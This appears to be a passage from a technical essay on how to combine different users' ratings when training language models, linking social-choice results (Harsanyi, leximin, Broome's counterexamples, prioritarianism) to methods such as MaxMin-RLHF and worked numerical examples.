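- The same rating is a fraction m of the way from 0 to 2 − m, so 2 − m has the value 3/2.
- Between 1 and 2 − m, the point is 1 + m − m², and its value is 5/4.
- Between 2m − m² and 1 + m − m², the point is 3m − 2m², and its value is halfway between 3/4 and 5/4, which is 1.

Only the rating 1 has the value 1, so 3m − 2m² = 1. Since m is less than 1, m = 1/2. The rating halfway between any two others therefore has a value halfway between their values, and by continuity g must be a straight line.

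Maskin calls the condition "full comparability", but he points out that it is also a restriction, because it prevents the rule from using absolute levels. He cites Sen's suggestion that there may be a point on the scale "below which misery dominates". Someone who believes in such a point will object to a condition that stops the rule from taking it into account.

Maskin's condition is reasonable if a common change in the ratings only relabels them, as when a survey that ran from 0 to 10 is recorded from 1 to 11. A prioritarian can accept that relabelling shouldn't matter and adjust her transform to the new labels. But the condition keeps the transform fixed, so it also treats a real improvement of 5 points for everybody as relabelling. The prioritarian has good reason to reject this, because such an improvement may well make priority to the worst off less urgent. The condition therefore assumes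 much of what it is meant to prove against her.

Other assumptions also lead to a linear transform. Maskin reports that d'Aspremont and Gevers had already derived utilitarianism by assuming that only gains and losses, not levels, can be compared between people. *From separability to unweighted sum* (Ng, 2000) starts from separability and adds an axiom in the spirit of individualism.

### Harsanyi's route through uncertain results

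Harsanyi also argued for adding up without assuming separability. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) presents a form of his argument that starts from two assumptions about prospects. The first is that each person's preferences and the social preferences satisfy expected utility theory, on which the utility of a prospect is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The second is the Pareto principle for prospects. Harsanyi proved that, under these assumptions, social utility must be a sum of individual utilities.

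Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof needs only two users, A and B. Each user's worst level has utility 0 and best level has utility 1. A level in between has utility p if it is as good for that user as a gamble that gives the best level with probability p and the worst level otherwise. The proof then compares two prospects that depend on a fair coin, where a and b are utilities for A and B.

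| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | A at a, B at b | A at 0, B at 0 |
| Prospect 2 | A at a, B at 0 | A at 0, B at b |

Each user has the same chances under both prospects, so by the Pareto principle the prospects are equally good. Let U(a, b) be the social utility when A is at a and B is at b, with U(0, 0) = 0. The average social utility is half of U(a, b) for prospect 1 and half the sum of U(a, 0) and U(0, b) for prospect 2. The two averages must be equal, so U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).

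The last step is to find U(a, 0). With B fixed at 0, level a is as good for A as a chance a of her best level, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. U(a, 0) is therefore a times a fixed weight, and the same holds for B. Social utility is thus a weighted sum of the two users' utilities.

Scoring by twice the lower rating plus the higher conflicts with these assumptions, although separability could not exclude it for two users. Suppose a designer ranks prospects by their average score. An even chance of (6, 6) or (0, 0) averages 9, while an even chance of (6, 0) or (0, 6) averages 6, even though each user has an even chance of 6 or 0 in both cases.

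Harsanyi's theorem adds up utility as measured by attitudes to risk, which may differ from well-being. Sen objected that the theorem therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. If 25 units of well-being for certain are as good for someone as an even chance of 100 or 0, the theorem adds square roots of well-being, and the result is prioritarian. To make utility a linear function of well-being, the designer also has to assume that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives her more well-being on average. This implies that keeping her current well-being is just as good for her as an even chance of doubling it or losing it all.

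Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome finds this implausible at first sight, but they defend it indirectly. Given impartiality, the theorem already requires the same attitude to risk to be right for everyone, and neutrality stands out among the candidates because it is symmetric. That may be a reason to choose neutrality if everyone must share one attitude, but it does little to make the gamble more attractive.

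Broome also explains that when people are allowed to have their own probabilities, the theorem's assumptions can all be true only if everyone agrees on the probability of every event. This is another reason to apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, which lets the social preferences use their own probabilities. But Broome doubts that outcomes can be separated from prospects so neatly. Even a swim with friends is a prospect, because the swimmer might get cramp and drown. The same difficulty arises when a user rates an answer containing medical advice, because her rating depends partly on how likely she thinks the advice is to work.

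## Which ways of combining ratings ignore indifferent users

A rule ignores C, who rates both options the same, if raising or lowering that shared rating never changes the ranking. Sums meet this condition, by the theorem. Some rules that designers choose to protect badly served users violate it, including the one used in a well-known family of training methods.

### Sums of ratings, square roots and logarithms

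If users A, B and C rate an option a, b and c, a weighted mean gives it the score w₁a + w₂b + w₃c, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. When C rates two options equally, C's term is the same in both scores and cancels when they are compared, so C doesn't affect which option scores higher. The same is true of the sum of square roots, √a + √b + √c, as long as no rating is negative.

The sum of logarithms, log a + log b + log c, ranks options by the product of their ratings, which economists call Nash welfare. It ignores indifferent users if every rating is above zero. But if C rates both options 0, both products are 0 and the options tie, no matter how A and B rate them. The rule therefore violates both strong separability and the Pareto principle if a designer allows ratings of zero.

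*GTAlign* (2025) combines the user's welfare and the language model's welfare by taking the square root of their product. It adopts the product partly because of how it behaves at zero. Its justification requires that the total always rise when one party gains at no cost to the other, and that the total stay at zero while either party is at zero. No rule can meet both requirements, because if the model is at 0 and the user rises from 1 to 2, the total would have to rise and also stay at zero.

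*TriAlign* (2026) uses the sum of logarithms to train one model for several social groups, because maximising the average could favour the majority or groups that already do well. It adds a small constant ε to each group's result before taking the logarithm. A group whose result is always zero then contributes log ε to every total, so the other groups' results still affect which option scores highest. The constant is for numerical stability, but it also determines how much priority the worst-off groups get. With ε = 0.01, raising one group from 0 to 0.01 adds as much to the total as raising another from 0.49 to 0.99.

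Another version, from bargaining theory, subtracts the lowest rating each user gives any possible answer before multiplying, so that the starting point of each user's scale doesn't matter. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* mentions this version as a possible extension. It fails when a user is indifferent between all answers. If C rates every possible answer 2, C's ratings all become 0 after the subtraction. Every product is then 0, so A's and B's ratings have no effect.

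### The lowest rating, and weights that depend on rank

Maximin scores an option by its lowest rating, min(a, b, c). In the original example, A and B rate x at (8, 4) and y at (5, 6). If C rates both options at 2, both score 2 and tie. If C rates both at 9, x scores 4 and y scores 5, so y wins. C's rating can turn a difference between the options into a tie but can't reverse it, because it only caps both scores. Maximin isn't even weakly separable, since raising A's rating doesn't change the score while C's rating is the lowest.

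A rank-weighted sum is less extreme. It sorts the ratings and gives lower ones more weight. With three users, for example, it could add three times the lowest rating, twice the middle one, and the highest. Suppose A rates x at 4 and y at 8, while B rates x at 17 and y at 10.

| C's rating of both options | Score for x | Score for y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3·0 + 2·4 + 17 = 25 | 3·0 + 2·8 + 10 = 26 | y |
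| 20 | 3·4 + 2·17 + 20 = 66 | 3·8 + 2·10 + 20 = 64 | x |

Choosing y instead of x raises A's rating by 4 points and lowers B's by 7. When C's rating is 0, C has a weight of 3, A has 2 and B has 1, so A's weighted gain of 8 is larger than B's weighted loss of 7. When C's rating is 20, A has a weight of 3 and B has 2, so B's weighted loss of 14 is larger than A's weighted gain of 12.

Applying these weights gives the same score as doubling the total rating and subtracting the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. Raising C's rating from 0 to 20 narrows that gap from 17 to 16 under x but widens it from 10 to 12 under y. A designer who objects to gaps between users may want this result, and Broome's counterexamples show why.

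Other unequal weights fail too. If A is worse off than B under both options, C can come first, second or third in the order. The ratio of A's weight to B's is the same in all three cases only if the three weights are equal. Maximin (weights 1, 0 and 0) and the median (0, 1 and 0) are special cases of unequal weights.

### Why leximin passes

Leximin, which settles ties in the lowest rating by the next lowest and so on, is equivalent to counting the users at each level under both options, from the bottom of the scale up, until the counts differ. The option with fewer users at that level wins. An indifferent user adds one to both counts at her own level, so she never affects the result. In the original example, y wins whether C is at 2 or at 9, because x leaves B at 4 and y leaves nobody there.

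Leximin isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't imply that it's additive. If ratings vary continuously between 0 and 10, no way of giving each option a single score can reproduce leximin's ranking. For each level s below 10, leximin ranks (s, 10) above (s, s), so there must be a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because (t, t) ranks above (s, 10) whenever t is higher than s. Each gap would have to contain a fraction that lies in no other gap, but there are more levels than fractions. So leximin can rank options, but it can't be turned into the reward that training needs.

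On a coarse rating scale, a sum of penalties can reproduce leximin, the rule that compares options by their worst-off user and breaks ties by the next worst-off. With three users and whole-number ratings, each user at level r gets a penalty of 4⁻ʳ, and the option with the smallest total ranks first. One user at level 2 adds 1/16, which is more than the 3/64 added by three users at level 3, so the lowest level where two options have different numbers of users always decides between them. The penalty grows steeply as ratings fall, and at 0 it is about a million times the penalty at 10. With a thousand users, the same construction multiplies the penalty by more than a thousand at each step down.

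D'Aspremont and Gevers showed which assumptions single out leximin. Suppose a designer trusts comparisons of levels, such as "A is worse off than B", but not comparisons of gains. Her rule must then give the same ranking if she applies the same order-preserving change to everyone's ratings. If the rule also satisfies the Pareto principle, impartiality and strong separability, it must be either leximin or its mirror image, which favours the best-off. A mild equity condition rules out the mirror image.

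To see why, suppose A rates one option 1 and another 2, while B rates them 10 and 3. Relabelling 1, 2, 3 and 10 as 1, 8, 9 and 10 changes A's gain from switching to the second option from 1 point to 7, and B's loss from 7 points to 1. The relabelling can't change how the options are ranked, so the ranking can't depend on the size of the gains and losses, only on who is worse off. Separability extends this result from conflicts between two people to larger groups. Without it, a rule could compare medians first and use the lowest and highest ratings only to break ties.

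| Rule | Score of an option | Ignores indifferent users? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | w₁a + w₂b + w₃c | Yes | C's term cancels |
| Sum of square roots | √a + √b + √c | Yes | C's term cancels |
| Sum of logarithms | log a + log b + log c | Yes, if all ratings are above 0 | With C at 0, every product is 0 |
| Maximin | min(a, b, c) | No | A low rating from C hides differences between A and B |
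| Leximin | None on a continuous scale | Yes | C adds one to both counts |
| Rank-weighted sum | 3·lowest + 2·middle + highest | No, unless the weights are equal | C's rank changes the weights of A and B |

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built a training method on maximin. It first sorts users into groups and fits a separate reward model for each. An algorithm assigns each user to the group whose reward model makes her recorded choices most likely, refits the models, and repeats. The second stage trains the language model π to maximise

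min over groups u of E_π[r_u] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where E_π[r_u] is group u's average reward and the last term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward, less the penalty.

In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the users. The 60 training users came from two groups with different preferences. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows, for three such pairs of groups, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by the second group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original.

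| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled reward, equal groups | Pooled reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Third | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Its advantage there is 8 points for the first pair but only 2 or 3 for the others, and with 50 test prompts, such small differences could easily be chance. The baselines also all use one pooled reward model, so the results don't show whether the improvement comes from the maximin rule or just from modelling the groups separately.

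A smaller experiment has the same problem. The majority wanted positive film reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and each group was almost indifferent to what the other wanted. Pooled training produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. But a short positive review suits both groups, so averaging their separate rewards would favour it too.

Maximin also requires the groups' rewards to share a zero point, which comparisons don't provide. A Bradley–Terry model fits a group's choices equally well if 5 is added to every reward, but the addition can change which group counts as worst-off. Unless developers can align the groups' scales some other way, the choice of group to train for is partly arbitrary.

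*MPO* (2025) adds that such methods are unstable and need a lot of computation because they involve several reward models and competing objectives. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) points out that a minority with few recorded choices gets an inaccurate reward model, so maximin may optimize the wrong goal for that group. Its method keeps the maximin objective but learns common features from everyone's choices and separate weights for each group.

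In a film-review task where the minority made up 1% of the data, the new method raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687. Training with the true rewards gave 0.808. On school mathematics problems, the new method did better for minorities of 1%, 5% and 10%, but worse at 15% and 20%.

### When the worst-off group is indifferent

Now suppose A, B and C are groups that rate outputs on a common scale, and C gives every possible output a 2. Training could make the model much better for A and B.

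| | A | B | C | Lowest | Lowest minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Improved model | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |

As long as A's and B's average ratings stay above 2, the lowest average is C's, which is 2 whatever the model does. Only the penalty for changing the model then affects the objective, so the original model scores highest. The algorithm selects C at every step and, because no answer is better for C than any other, leaves the model unchanged. A and B's preferences have no effect, even when A and B agree.

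A group that is indifferent on every subject is probably rare, and Mukherjee and colleagues exclude such groups. They assume that every group has at least one prompt on which any two answers differ in reward by more than some minimum. They call this assumption very natural, since otherwise a model might be unable to tell answers apart.

However, they also report a lemma which suggests that maximin tends to select groups with weak preferences. According to the lemma, if we trained a separate model for each group with the usual penalty, the worst-off group's model would spread its probability most widely over different answers. This can't be true for every choice of zero point on each group's scale, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes their level without changing the group's model. But if the lemma holds for the scales in use, the groups that care least will often direct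 the training.

Partial indifference can cause milder versions of the problem. In the film-review experiment, the minority cared about length but hardly at all about tone. While the minority is worst-off, training rewards only shorter reviews. The majority's preference for positive reviews counts only once the majority is worst-off, which would never happen if the minority stayed worst-off even with the shortest reviews. If a developer instead takes the lowest rating separately for each answer, the model learns nothing from a prompt on which C is indifferent and worst-off, even if C cares about the other prompts.

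The problem also arises when the objective is a loss rather than a reward. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization, which minimises the largest training loss of any group. Suppose the loss is the usual logistic one and C chooses at random. C's expected loss is then at least log 2, about 0.69 per comparison, whatever the model predicts. A model that predicts no preferences has exactly this loss for every group, so it already minimises the largest loss without having learned anything about A or B.

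### Leximin and strongly bent sums as remedies

Leximin avoids the flat objective when C is exactly indifferent. C rates both models 2, so leximin compares the next lowest rating and ranks the improved model higher. A developer couldn't turn leximin into one reward on a continuous scale, but she could train in stages, first raising the lowest group's ratings and then the next lowest group's without letting the first group's fall.

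Fitted rewards are almost never exactly equal. If errors in C's reward model put the original at 2.001 and the improved model at 2.000, leximin prefers the original despite the 4-point gains for A and B. The developer could treat differences below 0.05 as ties, but then her ranking would not be transitive, because 2.00 would tie with 2.04 and 2.04 with 2.08, while 2.08 would beat 2.00.

A sum with a strongly bent transform also gives priority to the worst-off, and C's term still cancels. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park and colleagues score an option with N users by

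(1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(α·rᵢ) ),

or by the mean when α = 0. Negative values of α favour the worse off. (Positive values favour unequal outcomes, which breaks the paper's own axiom in favour of more equal distributions.) Every finite α satisfies strong separability, because the logarithm doesn't affect the order of the sums inside it.

As α falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest rating. Park and colleagues call this limit "Leximin-based", which is partly right. For any two options that leximin doesn't tie, a sufficiently negative α gives the same ranking as leximin. But at the limit itself the score is the minimum, so the rule is maximin and the objective is flat again. *Projection Optimization* (2025) connects max-min training with the same kind of limit in a family of rules based on powers.

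The paper treats the score with the logarithm and the sum without it as equivalent because both have the same best policy. This isn't true in general with a penalty for changing the model, because the size of the reward gap then matters. An example is α = −1 with A and B both rising from 5 to 9.

| C's level | Gain in reward, with the logarithm | Gain in reward, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
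| 9 | 3.60 | 0.004 |

If the change adds 0.5 to the penalty, the version with the logarithm accepts it when C is at 9 and rejects it when C is at 2. The decision therefore depends on C's level, even though the rule's ranking of the outputs themselves is strongly separable. Leaving out the logarithm would let a developer ignore C.

Even then, a strong bend gives very little weight to gains for people who are already fairly well off. At α = −3, the improvement for A and B is worth less than a ten-millionth of a point. A much weaker penalty would let it count, but a small gain at level 2 would still count about 8,000 times as much as an equal gain at level 5. An error of 0.001 in C's fitted reward would then outweigh any improvement for A above 5, however large. So a bent sum avoids the flat objective only if the bend is moderate, and then large gains for A and B can sometimes outweigh a loss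 for someone worse off.

There is little evidence about which value of α works best. Park and colleagues tried five values, including plus and minus infinity as limits, on summaries of Reddit posts. However, they combined scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence rather than different people's ratings, and they reported only sample summaries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work connecting social choice to training as still at the preprint stage rather than settled practice.

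*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) compares rules more directly, while keeping each group's data separate. It tested the minimum, average and maximum of the groups' rewards against an adaptive rule called alpha aggregation. The adaptive rule did best for the worst-served group, better even than training on the minimum, possibly because the minimum uses information from only one group at a time. In the runs that trained on one particular type of reward, the worst-served group's score was between about 0.35 and 0.53, depending on the evaluation measure.

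*APPA* (2026) also uses adaptive alpha aggregation during training. Each fixed α ignores indifferent users, but adapting α can let their scores affect the result. If a low score for C, who is indifferent, leads the system to choose a more negative α, the worse off of A and B gets extra priority because of a score that training can't change.

An additive rule can also lead a system to spend effort on indifferent users when it chooses whom to ask for feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a weighted sum of transformed utilities, where a user's utility is higher the more accurately the system knows her choices. With a linear transform and equal weights, the best plan is to ask about the choices with the largest expected errors. If the system's predicted probabilities are correct, its expected squared error is 0.25 for a user who picks either answer with equal probability and 0.09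 for one who picks her favourite 90% of the time. The system therefore asks the indifferent user first, though she would be equally happy with either answer.

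## Broome's counterexamples

A rule that ignores indifferent users settles a dispute between two people in the same way whether everyone else is better off than them, worse off or equally well off. The philosopher John Broome constructed two examples in which someone who cares about equality would object to this. Both first appeared in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), and he used them again in *Equality versus Priority* (2015) to distinguish prioritarianism from egalitarianism.

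In *Lessons from economics*, Broome describes prioritarianism and egalitarianism as both satisfying the Pareto principle, impartiality and the Pigou–Dalton condition, which says that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement as long as the two don't change places. Among the rankings that meet these requirements, the strongly separable ones are prioritarian and the rest are egalitarian. For an egalitarian, unlike a prioritarian, the weight of a person's gain can depend on how well off other people are.

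### Eleven people

Broome's first example has four distributions, C to F. (In this section these letters don't stand for users.) Only two of the eleven people, whom we can call Anna and Ben, are concerned.

| Distribution | Anna | Ben | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Anna and Ben face the same change from C to D as from E to F, while the other nine stay at 2 in one case and at 1 in the other. Strong separability therefore requires C to rank above D exactly when E ranks above F.

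An egalitarian may want to rank C above D and F above E. C is perfectly equal, and she may think one extra point in total isn't worth giving that up. E is already unequal, so she may prefer the larger total in F.

No additive rule with the same transform V for everyone can agree with her on both comparisons, because both depend on whether V(4) + V(1) is larger than 2V(2). Plain ratings give 5 against 4 and square roots give 3 against 2.83, so D and F win under either transform. Minus one divided by the rating gives −1.25 against −1, so C and E win. With logarithms both comparisons are ties, because 4 × 1 = 2 × 2.

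We can check that the egalitarian's pattern is consistent by finding a score that produces it. To calculate one, we add up the gaps between every pair of people, divide the sum by 11, and subtract half of the result from the total rating.

| Distribution | Total | Sum of gaps | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 22 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| D | 23 | 30 | 1.36 | 21.64 |
| E | 13 | 18 | 0.82 | 12.18 |
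| F | 14 | 30 | 1.36 | 12.64 |

C beats D and F beats E for any penalty between 1/30 and 1/12 of a point per point of gap. The table uses 1/22. Moving Anna and Ben from 2 each to 4 and 1 always adds one point to the total, but it adds 30 points of gaps when the others are at 2 and only 12 when the others are at 1.

This score is a rank-weighted sum in another form. The lowest of the eleven ratings has a weight of about 1.45, and the weights fall in equal steps to about 0.55 for the highest. Ben loses one point in both comparisons. From C to D, his loss has a weight of 1.45 because it puts him below everyone else. From E to F, it has a weight of only 0.64 because he drops to the level of the other nine. Anna's two points are together worth 1.09 in both comparisons.

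All the weights are positive, so the score satisfies the Pareto principle. It is also complete, transitive, continuous and impartial. The example therefore shows that someone can rank C above D and F above E without being confused, though it doesn't show that these rankings are right. Someone who accepts only one of them can keep strong separability and choose a transform that gives that ranking, so the example casts doubt on strong separability only for people who find both rankings convincing.

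Another way to measure equality is to count equal pairs of people. Arrhenius and Mosquera's *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered* develops a view on which equal pairs have positive value and unequal pairs have negative value. C has 55 equal pairs and D has 36. E has 37, while F has 45, because Ben joins the nine people at 1. Someone who counts equal pairs can therefore prefer F to E partly for its equality, even though F's gaps are larger in total.

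### The parallel with Allais's lotteries

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a similar pattern in choices between lotteries. The eleven people become eleven equally likely tickets, and the ticket drawn determines what one person receives. C then gives her 2 for certain, while D gives her 4 on one ticket, 1 on another and 2 on the remaining nine. If she values certainty, she may choose C. Neither E nor F offers a certain outcome, so between those two she may choose F for its chance of 4.

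This violates expected utility theory, because nine tickets pay the same whichever lottery she chooses and so should not affect the comparison. Those tickets correspond to the indifferent users, and the certainty of C to its perfect equality.

A common defence of expected utility theory is that only one ticket ever comes up. If she draws Anna's ticket, it makes no difference to her what Ben's would have paid. People are not alternatives to one another in this way. All eleven of them exist at once, so Ben really is below nine others in D. That makes it harder to dismiss the egalitarian's pattern than the gambler's. (Broome's own way of reconciling the egalitarian with separability is to count the unfairness Ben suffers as part of how well off he is.)

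### Equal chances and unequal results

Broome's second example has just two people and a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| G: Anna, Ben | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| H: Anna, Ben | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

Each person has an even chance of 2 or 1 under both prospects. But Anna and Ben always end up equal under G and unequal under H, so an egalitarian will prefer G. With the gap penalty, G averages 3 and H averages 2.75. For a prioritarian who judges a prospect by its average value, the two tie for any V, because G is worth 2V(2) or 2V(1) with equal chance, which averages V(2) + V(1), and H is worth V(2) + V(1) however the coin lands.

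Broome says this example strictly divides the two views. An egalitarian need not accept the pattern in the first example. If she penalizes gaps heavily enough, she ranks C above D and E above F, as some prioritarians do. Another egalitarian rule, which Broome uses for a different purpose, multiplies the ratings of every pair of people and adds the products. It scores C at 220 and D at 238, and E at 76 and F at 85, so it ranks D above C and F above E, as utilitarianism does, although it isn't strongly separable. A person's verdicts on C to F may therefore not show which view she holds. Her verdict on G and H should, since according to Broome egalitarianism necessarily favours G and prioritarianism necessarily ranks them equally.

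"Necessarily" is a little too strong, because the prospects also differ in risk. The total is 4 or 2 under G and always 3 under H. An egalitarian who was also very averse to a bad result for the whole group could prefer H. Broome's claim holds for an egalitarian who has no separate objection to gambling with the total.

Ranking G above H conflicts with the Pareto principle for prospects, since each person has the same chances under both. The conflict can also arise when H is better on average for both people. If each 2 in H is raised to 2.2, Anna and Ben each average 1.6 instead of 1.5. With the gap penalty, the improved H averages 2.9, still below G's 3, so G ranks higher even though it gives both people a lower average. Anyone who would still prefer G after a small improvement in H has to accept results like this.

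The example does not refute strong separability for results that are certain. With two people, strong separability adds nothing to the Pareto principle. Every impartial rule that satisfies that principle ranks (2, 2) first and (1, 1) last, with (2, 1) and (1, 2) tied between them. The disagreement is over how far apart these results are in value, which matters only for gambles.

### The same example with two kinds of prompt

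A system that answers two kinds of prompt can have the same structure. Suppose Anna and Ben ask about cooking and gardening equally often. Under policy G, both users rate the cooking answers 2 and the gardening answers 1. Policy H answers cooking questions in the style Anna likes, so she rates those answers 2 and Ben rates them 1. It answers gardening questions in the style Ben likes, so he rates those answers 2 and Anna rates them 1.

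| Rule | G | H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all the ratings | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Take the lower rating for each kind of prompt, then average | 1.5 | 1 | G wins |
| Average each user's ratings, then take the lower average | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |

So a designer who wants to protect the worse-off user must decide whether to identify that user on each prompt separately or across all prompts together. MaxMin-RLHF trains for the group with the lowest average reward across all prompts, so it would not distinguish the two policies.

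An important difference from Broome's coin is that both kinds of prompt actually arrive. A coin lands on only one side, so under H either Anna or Ben ends up behind the other. If Anna and Ben each send many prompts of both kinds, H serves them equally well in the long run, and an egalitarian who cares about how people fare overall has no objection to it. She can still object if they use the system only once, or if good answers of one kind can't make up for bad answers of the other, as when good film recommendations do little to make up for bad medical advice.

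### Why some people reject the intuition

Utilitarians can deny that there is any reason to prefer G, because the expected total is 3 under both prospects. If Ben resents the inequality, his ratings should already reflect that, so utilitarians see nothing more to count. They say the same about the first example, where D and F each have the larger total.

Prioritarians also rank G and H equally, even though they give more weight to benefits for the badly off. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the priority view in a 1991 lecture, held that these benefits matter more because the people receiving them are "at a lower absolute level", whether or not anyone else is better off. On this view, Ben's move from 1 to 2 is equally valuable whether Anna is at 1 or 2, so H can't be worse than G.

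Parfit's main argument against egalitarians was the levelling-down objection. Lowering Anna from 4 to 1 in F would leave all eleven people at 1 and benefit nobody. Parfit thought that egalitarians must call this an improvement in one respect, because it removes all inequality, and he found that implausible. The gap penalty does fall from 1.36 to 0, but the overall score drops from 12.64 to 11.

Broome thinks the objection fails. First, levelling down doesn't raise any term in the sum of pairwise products, so an egalitarian who uses that rule seems to have no reason to call levelling down better in any respect. Second, if a drop in measured inequality counts as an improvement in one respect, then prioritarians must also accept that levelling down is better in that respect. Broome measures the badness of a distribution's inequality as the total rating minus the value that the theory assigns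 to the distribution. For the sum of square roots, levelling down reduces this badness too.

His measure is odd, since with square roots it gives a badness of 4 when two people are both at 4 and there is no inequality. But we can repair it. For a prioritarian who adds square roots, the distribution (4, 1) is exactly as good as 2.25 for each person. Its total of 5 therefore does no more good than a total of 4.5 shared equally, and the missing 0.5 is a cost of inequality. Levelling down to (1, 1) reduces this cost to zero. Parfit would answer that a prioritarian regards the cost as a by-product of the formula, not as something bad in itself. Broome replies that the cost is a mathematical necessity, and he can't see why the badness of inequality should be intrinsic to one formula and only instrumental in the other.

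The levelling-down objection is therefore a weak reason to reject the egalitarian's intuitions. Broome thinks by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism is Harsanyi's theorem, which derives an additive form from assumptions about prospects. He points out a surprising consequence of the theorem, which is that the same transform determines both how bad inequality is and how bad risk is for a single person, so the two must match exactly. Many people would expect them to differ, because sharing benefits between Anna and Ben raises questions of fairness, and weighing Anna's chances against each other doesn't. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. Broome thinks an egalitarian who agrees with Diamond still has to say which of the theorem's assumptions is false.

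*Aggregation and the structure of value* (2025) gives another argument for adding up, one that doesn't depend on risk. It derives an additive view from two principles about time. The first is that how lives line up in time can't matter in itself. The second is, roughly, that one world can't be better than another unless it is better within some period. An egalitarian who compares whole lives has a reason to resist the second principle. If Anna lives in one century and Ben in the next, the egalitarian may still think the inequality between them matters, even though it doesn't lie within either century.

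### Fleurbaey's transformed sum

The economist Marc Fleurbaey questioned whether prioritarians have to rank G and H equally. They could transform the sum as well as the ratings, for example by valuing a distribution at the single level that would be just as good if everyone had it. With square roots, (2, 2) has the value 2, (1, 1) has the value 1, and (2, 1) has the value 1.457, the square of the average root. G then averages 1.5 and H averages 1.457, so G ranks higher. When there is no uncertainty, this rule ranks distributions as the sum of square roots does, because squaring the average root doesn't change their order.

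Broome answers that the rule is no longer prioritarian. Raising Ben from 1 to 2 adds 0.457 to the value if Anna is at 1, but 0.543 if she is at 2. How much Ben's gain adds therefore depends on Anna's level, which Parfit denied.

Whether this answer succeeds depends on how we define prioritarianism. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome defines it by how it ranks distributions, and Fleurbaey's rule fits that definition. The rule doesn't qualify if we also require each person's contribution to be independent under uncertainty. On either definition, G and H don't count against strong separability for results that are certain, because Fleurbaey's rule satisfies that condition and still ranks G above H.

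Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, gives a separate reason to avoid the outer transform. Robinson Crusoe is alone on his island and can choose either 4 for certain or a fair coin flip that gives 9 or 0. Friday then arrives, and Robinson's choice does not affect him. Each value in the table is the square of the sum of square roots, averaged over the two outcomes of the coin flip.

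| Friday's level | Robinson takes the gamble | Robinson plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, or at 0 | 4.5 | 4 |
| At 1 | 8.5 | 9 |

The gamble is better without Friday but worse when he is present at level 1, although he has nothing at stake. Rabinowicz finds this counter-intuitive and concludes that prioritarians should leave the sum as it is. He writes as if Friday's mere arrival reversed the verdict, which isn't quite right, because with these numbers Friday's level must also be above 0.25. This makes it harder to ignore indifferent users, since designers would have to know Friday's level as well as whether he is there, even though the rule would ignore him if Robinson's results were certain.

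### Better for each person but worse overall

Rabinowicz's version of prioritarianism ranks G and H equally. He aims to defend the view against a different worry of Broome's, that it may not make sense at all. Prioritarians say that two benefits can be the same size and still count for different amounts, so they need a measure of size that doesn't depend on how much a benefit counts. In *Weighing Goods* Broome thought there was none, because he took the size of a benefit to be just the amount it counts. According to Rabinowicz, Broome later withdrew this because it makes sense to say that a given amount of good would be better if it went to one person rather than another. The 2015 article still raises a doubt about whether prioritarianism is intelligible.

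Rabinowicz proposes using gambles to measure benefits. If 10 for certain is exactly as good for Anna as an even chance of 15 or 5, then the step from 5 to 10 benefits her as much as the step from 10 to 15. Prioritarians can accept this measure and add, as a separate moral claim, that the step from 5 to 10 matters more. This avoids Broome's worry, but prioritarians must then give up the Pareto principle for prospects.

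Suppose Anna and Ben can each have 10 for certain, or a coin flip can decide which of them gets 16 and which gets 5. The gamble is better for both, since each averages 10.5. If the moral value of a result is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, the safe option is worth 6.32, while the gamble is worth 6.24 whichever way the coin lands. By dominance, the safe option is better overall, even though it is worse for both people. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested to Rabinowicz that a prioritarian could keep the Pareto principle and give up dominance instead. Rabinowicz considers that too radical, because the gamble would then be better despite having a worse result however the coin lands.

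He justifies the choice by treating priority weights as a response to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism treats different people as if they were one, letting one person's gain make up for another's loss as easily as if both belonged to the same life. If they are a response to this complaint, the weights belong in moral comparisons, not in working out what is good for Anna alone. Parfit told Rabinowicz that he understood the view in the same way.

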